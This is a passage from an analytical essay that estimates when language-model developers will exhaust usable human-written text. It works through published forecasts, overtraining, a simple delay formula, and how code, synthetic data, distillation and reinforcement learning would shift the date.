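In the example of the two developers, 5 trillion code tokens added 5% to a collection of 100 trillion text tokens. The faster demand for text grows, the less time that 5% adds. In forecasts, text runs out when the largest training dataset becomes as big as the whole usable stock, because new models can reuse the text that earlier models trained on.

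### The 2024 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in the 2024 version of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues. They started from datasets of about 10 trillion tokens that grow 2.4-fold a year. In the paper's main figure, the stock after adjustments for quality and repetition is about 400 trillion tokens, while their published summary rounds it to 300 trillion. At 400 trillion, the stock is 40 times the size of the datasets:

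2.4^t = 40, so t = ln 40/ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2 years

Counting from 2024 gives 2028, which is also their median date. A stock of 300 trillion tokens would last 3.9 years, so using one figure rather than the other changes the date by only four months.

The team combined this projection with a second one based on computing power. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the amount of text grows as the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the demand for text doubles every year. A model trained on 400 trillion tokens would have 20 trillion parameters and need:

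6 · (20 × 10^12) · (400 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP

Villalobos and colleagues expect training runs of this size in 2028, so the two projections roughly agree.

Epoch AI's 80% interval for the date of a text shortage runs from 2026 to 2032. Its 90% interval for the stock of text runs from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, but if training datasets grow at a constant rate, this tenfold range shifts the date by only 2.6 years. Much of the uncertainty about the date must therefore come from uncertainty about how fast datasets will grow. New writing would delay the shortage by less than six months, since Epoch AI expects the indexed web to grow by only 50% by 2030.

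### How overtraining brings the date forward

Overtraining means giving a model fewer parameters and more text than would minimise its loss for the same training compute. The model performs somewhat worse than it could have, but it costs less to run. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, which is about 11 times the usual ratio.

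Since training compute is 6ND, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters k-fold on a fixed compute budget takes √k times as much text. Fivefold overtraining takes 2.2 times as much and brings the shortage forward by ln 2.2/ln 2.4, or about 0.9 years. Hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much and brings it forward by 2.6 years. These results match the dates given by Villalobos and colleagues, 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold.

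The hundredfold case comes from a simple model of a developer's profits, in which demand rises with the quality of the AI model and falls with its price. Depending on the assumptions about demand, the most profitable policy ranges from close to the 20-to-1 rule to about hundredfold overtraining at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The profit model shows that strong overtraining could be profitable, but it is not evidence that developers do it.

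The rule may also underestimate demand. The forum post *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024) compares several published fits and finds that the best ratio at large scale could be from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. A run of 7 × 10^27 FLOP would need about 150 trillion tokens at a ratio of 20, but 260 trillion at a ratio of 60. If token demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the higher ratio would bring the shortage forward by seven or eight months, even if no developer overtrained a model. But the post also cites a fit in which the best ratio falls as compute grows.

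### From extra supply to extra time

Suppose that the largest dataset now has D₀ tokens and grows g-fold a year, and that the stock is S. The stock lasts for ln(S/D₀)/ln g years. If other data multiply the supply by m, it lasts for ln(mS/D₀)/ln g years. The difference is the delay:

Delay = ln m/ln g

The delay does not depend on the size of the stock or the size of today's datasets. The table gives the delay if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, as in the historical trend, and if they double each year, as in the projection from compute.

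| Supply multiplied by | Delay at 2.4-fold growth | Delay at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 20 days | 26 days |
| 1.33 | 4 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 0.8 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 1.25 years | 1.6 years |
| 8 | 2.4 years | 3 years |

The first two rows show how long 5 trillion code tokens would postpone a text shortage for each of the two developers, assuming a code token is worth one text token. With 1 trillion code tokens, which is closer to the filtered public stock, the developer with 100 trillion text tokens would gain four or five days.

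Even a large increase in supply postpones the shortage only briefly, because demand multiplies too. If the largest dataset grows 2.4-fold a year, it uses only 3% of the stock four years before the shortage, 17% two years before and 42% one year before. A new source as large as the original stock would therefore postpone the shortage by less than ten months. Each further doubling of the supply takes twice as many new tokens as the last and adds the same amount of time. To postpone the shortage by five years, developers would need about 80 times the stock, or 32,000 trillion tokens, which is ten times the estimated amount of text on the whole web.

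The date of a text shortage depends much more on the amount of code than on its equivalence factor. Even if each code token were worth ten text tokens, 1 trillion of them would add only 10% to a collection of 100 trillion, which is 40 days of growth. The factor matters more for a developer with a small, carefully selected collection. For that developer, 5 trillion code tokens would postpone the shortage by about four months at a factor of 1 and about 40 days at a factor of 0.3.

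How long extra data postpones a shortage depends heavily on how fast training datasets grow, and estimates of that rate vary. An undated overview by Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, at which rate doubling the supply postpones a shortage by six months. Another undated Epoch AI page estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which implies that the amount of text used grows 2.2-fold a year.

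Growth in the demand for text could also slow. According to *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, the total capacity of leading AI chips grows only 2.3-fold a year. Training runs have grown faster than that, which is possible because a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of total capacity. If training runs eventually grew only as fast as total capacity, the demand for text would grow about 1.5-fold a year. Doubling the supply would then postpone a shortage by 1.7 years, and adding 5% would postpone it by about six weeks.

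### The record of the forecasts

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, with the medians of its two projections both falling in 2024. It estimated the stock of such text at about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens, and expected the larger stock of low-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050.

Villalobos and colleagues predicted demand well but greatly underestimated the stock of high-quality text. In 2024, Meta reported training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than the whole estimated stock, yet text did not run out. Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that about half of a high-quality dataset must come from books, papers and other curated sources. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than such sources, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Allowing for repeated training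 on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five.

Together, these corrections multiplied the supply by 10 to 25, far more than code could. By the delay formula, they postponed the projected shortage by 2.6 to 3.7 years, assuming datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. The growth estimate also changed. The 2022 version estimated that language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, 400 trillion tokens would have lasted until 2031.

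It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, since 2026 is only the start of its interval. But the sizes of recent datasets can be compared with the trend. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest dataset would have these sizes, in trillions of tokens:

| Year | Twofold growth | 2.4-fold growth | 3.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 24 | 37 |
| 2026 | 40 | 58 | 137 |
| 2027 | 80 | 138 | 507 |
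| 2028 | 160 | 332 | 1,874 |

Some datasets disclosed in 2026 are much smaller. Motif 3 has about 12.5 trillion tokens of training data, and Mellum 2 trained on 10.65 trillion, including repeated data. The Soofi project's figures for code imply a mix of about 23 trillion tokens for its first phase. None of these datasets comes from a developer with one of the largest budgets, so they are weak evidence of how much data frontier models use.

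The evidence for frontier models is less direct. According to Epoch AI's overview of dataset growth, the largest datasets contain tens of trillions of words, which is consistent with either twofold or 2.4-fold growth. Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all of that compute had gone into a single pass over text at 20 tokens per parameter, the dataset would have held about 41 trillion tokens. Training on more tokens per parameter would raise this figure, while repeating text or using some of the compute for other kinds of training would lower the number of unique tokens.

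These figures are roughly a tenth of the estimated stock. They don't support the scenario in which hundredfold overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2025, which would have required a dataset of about 300 trillion tokens. But some kinds of data are already scarce. The Mellum and Soofi teams both repeated their code two or three times, although neither had come close to using all the text on the web. Developers will probably run short of the best material first, while plenty of poorer text remains.

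### Whether a shortage would stop progress

*AI in 2030* says in one passage that public human-written text could plausibly run out before 2027, and in another that it could run out before 2030. It still concludes that developers are unlikely to run out of data overall by 2030, because they can also use synthetic data, images, video and audio.

The report suggests that these other media could multiply the public data stock by ten or more. If datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, as the report estimates, a tenfold increase would postpone a shortage by about 2.3 years. But the multiplier is again based on token counts, so it does not show that images would make up for missing text.

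Some researchers doubt that a shortage would matter much. O'Brien (2024), in *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*, quotes Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, who argues that developers don't necessarily need ever larger models and could build more capable systems by training models for particular tasks. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, replies in effect that scaling has probably been the most important source of progress, and that developers can't scale efficiently without more data. Papernot's argument is about whether developers will want more text, so it doesn't contradict the forecast of what happens if they do.

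Another objection is that power or chips will limit training before text does. Epoch AI's analysis of scaling up to 2030 found that electric power was likely to be the first constraint, followed by chips, and that they would allow training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would process about 820 trillion tokens. If between 51 and 204 trillion tokens of the indexed web are good enough to use, a developer would have to train on them between 4 and 16 times. Four passes would be worth somewhat less than the same amount of fresh text, but with sixteen, the later passes would add little. Whether text or power is the tighter limit therefore depends largely on how much of the web is good enough.

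*Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* is more optimistic. It assumes 100 trillion tokens of useful text, repeated 20 times, which would support a training run of 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP. With 2025 chips, that run would need about 30 gigawatts of power and $800 billion of equipment. The calculation treats all 20 passes as equally useful, but Chai and Xiong's measurements suggest that the later passes would be much less useful, in which case the text would support a smaller run.

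Developers who reach the limit can also enlarge the model without adding text, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 15 trillion parameters and 300 trillion tokens has a size penalty of about 0.013 and a text penalty of about 0.011. Adding parameters can remove only the size penalty. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve the model as much as a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited text. Undertraining would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, enough for progress to continue at a slowing rate for three to six years after text runs out.

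### Other remedies on the same scale

The delay formula makes it possible to compare code with other ways of stretching the supply:

| Remedy | Supply multiplied by | Delay at 2.4-fold growth | Delay at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion code tokens added to 100 trillion of text, factor 1 | 1.01 | 4 days | 5 days |
| Better selection of documents | 1.2 | 2.5 months | 3 months |
| Instant messages | 1.5 | 6 months | 7 months |
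| Images, video and audio, on Epoch AI's assumptions | 3 | 1.25 years | 1.6 years |
| A better recipe for training on scarce text | 5 | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |

The figure for selection comes from one experiment, cited by Villalobos and colleagues, in which choosing documents well helped about as much as adding 20% more data. They consider such methods unpromising because the gains tend to be modest. They estimate that using instant messages would delay a shortage of text by less than a year, and that using all private text, including posts on closed social networks, would delay it by about a year and a half.

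*Pre-training under infinite compute* used only 200 million tokens to estimate the fivefold gain from a better recipe. The gain may be much smaller with trillions of tokens. Part of it also comes from using repeated text better, and the 2024 forecast already counts repeated text in the stock.

All the rows describe one-time gains. An improvement that recurs every year helps more because it lowers the growth rate of demand. If developers found ways to manage with 20% less text each year, demand would grow 1.92-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and 400 trillion tokens would last 5.7 years instead of 4.2. The 20% is an illustration, but Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance about 2.5-fold a year, and an unknown part of this comes from using data more efficiently.

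Past improvements in algorithms did not reduce the use of text. Datasets still grew 2.4-fold a year, because developers used the improvements to build better models. If they continue to do so, the largest dataset will still match the stock of text around the same date, but the models trained on it will be better.

### Text written by models

Models can generate new text or rewrite existing text, for example by turning an article into questions and answers. A fixed addition of such text would postpone a shortage only briefly. A year of OpenAI's output at the 2024 rate, about 46 trillion tokens, would add 11.5% to a stock of 400 trillion. If demand for training tokens grows 2.4-fold a year, that would delay the shortage by about 45 days, even if every generated token were as useful as human text.

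Unlike code and images, model-written text can grow in supply along with computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the output available for training grew that fast, it would eventually outpace demand, which grows 2.4-fold a year, and the quantity of text would no longer determine when a shortage begins. But customers compete for the same capacity, and developers can't train on most of what models write for customers.

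The cost of generating good text is also manageable in principle. Epoch AI's estimate that writing the data takes about as much compute as training on it comes from a short calculation. If the model that writes the data has N parameters, a successor with ten times the compute has √10, or about 3.2, times as many. Epoch AI assumes that reasoning step by step makes the first model's text as good as its successor's, at ten times the usual cost of writing. The costs per training token are then:

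Writing: 10 · 2N = 20N operations

Training: 6 · 3.2N ≈ 19N operations

Compute is growing fourfold a year, which means it doubles every six months. If generating text doubles the compute a project needs, the project is delayed by six months. After that, developers could continue to scale with as much text as they have the compute to generate.

The assumption about quality is the weak point because it is based on how much reasoning improves a model's answers, and answers to questions differ from a broad sample of human writing. Epoch AI calls the calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of its main estimates. Papernot compares the loss of information from repeated training on model output to photocopying a photocopy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that his company had experimented with large amounts of synthetic data, but that it would be strange if the best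 way to train a model were to generate "a quadrillion tokens" and feed them back in.

These doubts apply less to programs and calculations, which a computer can check, than to ordinary prose, most of which has no comparable test. Model-written text may therefore postpone a shortage of training data in mathematics and programming long before it can do so in history or everyday knowledge.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the probabilities that a larger model assigns to each possible next token, can also save text without generating any. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* reports that Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, needed about half as many tokens for similar performance when trained this way. Halving the text needed has the same effect as doubling the supply, but distillation requires a larger model, so it doesn't postpone the date when the largest models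 run short.

### When spending moves to reinforcement learning

The forecasts assume that almost all training compute goes into pre-training. In reinforcement learning, another stage of training, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores its answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. The model generates most of the text it learns from, and people supply mainly the problems and ways to check the answers. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed tens of millions of tokens of human-written data for this stage, from which it generated trillions.

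A one-time shift of compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning modestly reduces the demand for text. If half of a fixed compute budget moves, the optimal amount of training text falls by a factor of √2, or about 30%. If demand doubles every year, this postpones the shortage by six months.

Extra data postpones a shortage for much longer if growth in pre-training compute slows for years. Suppose total training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, but compute for pre-training only doubles because the rest goes to reinforcement learning. Demand for text then grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, a year. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, a stock of 400 trillion would last 10.6 years, and any doubling of the supply would add two years. If pre-training compute stopped growing, the largest dataset might never reach the size of the stock.

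However, models that reason at length before answering produce many more tokens, which makes each parameter more expensive to run. This gives developers a stronger reason to train smaller models on more text. At twofold growth, fivefold overtraining brings the shortage forward by about 1.2 years, more than twice the delay from moving half the budget to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also changes what makes code valuable. *AI in 2030* expects hard problems with easily checked solutions to become particularly valuable, and gives software engineering as the main example. A repository with good tests can supply such problems. The Qwen Team, for example, built 800,000 tasks from existing programs. A repository's value for this purpose depends on the number and difficulty of its problems, which the count of code tokens doesn't measure. A small repository could therefore be worth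 more than a large one, though neither would add much to the supply of text.
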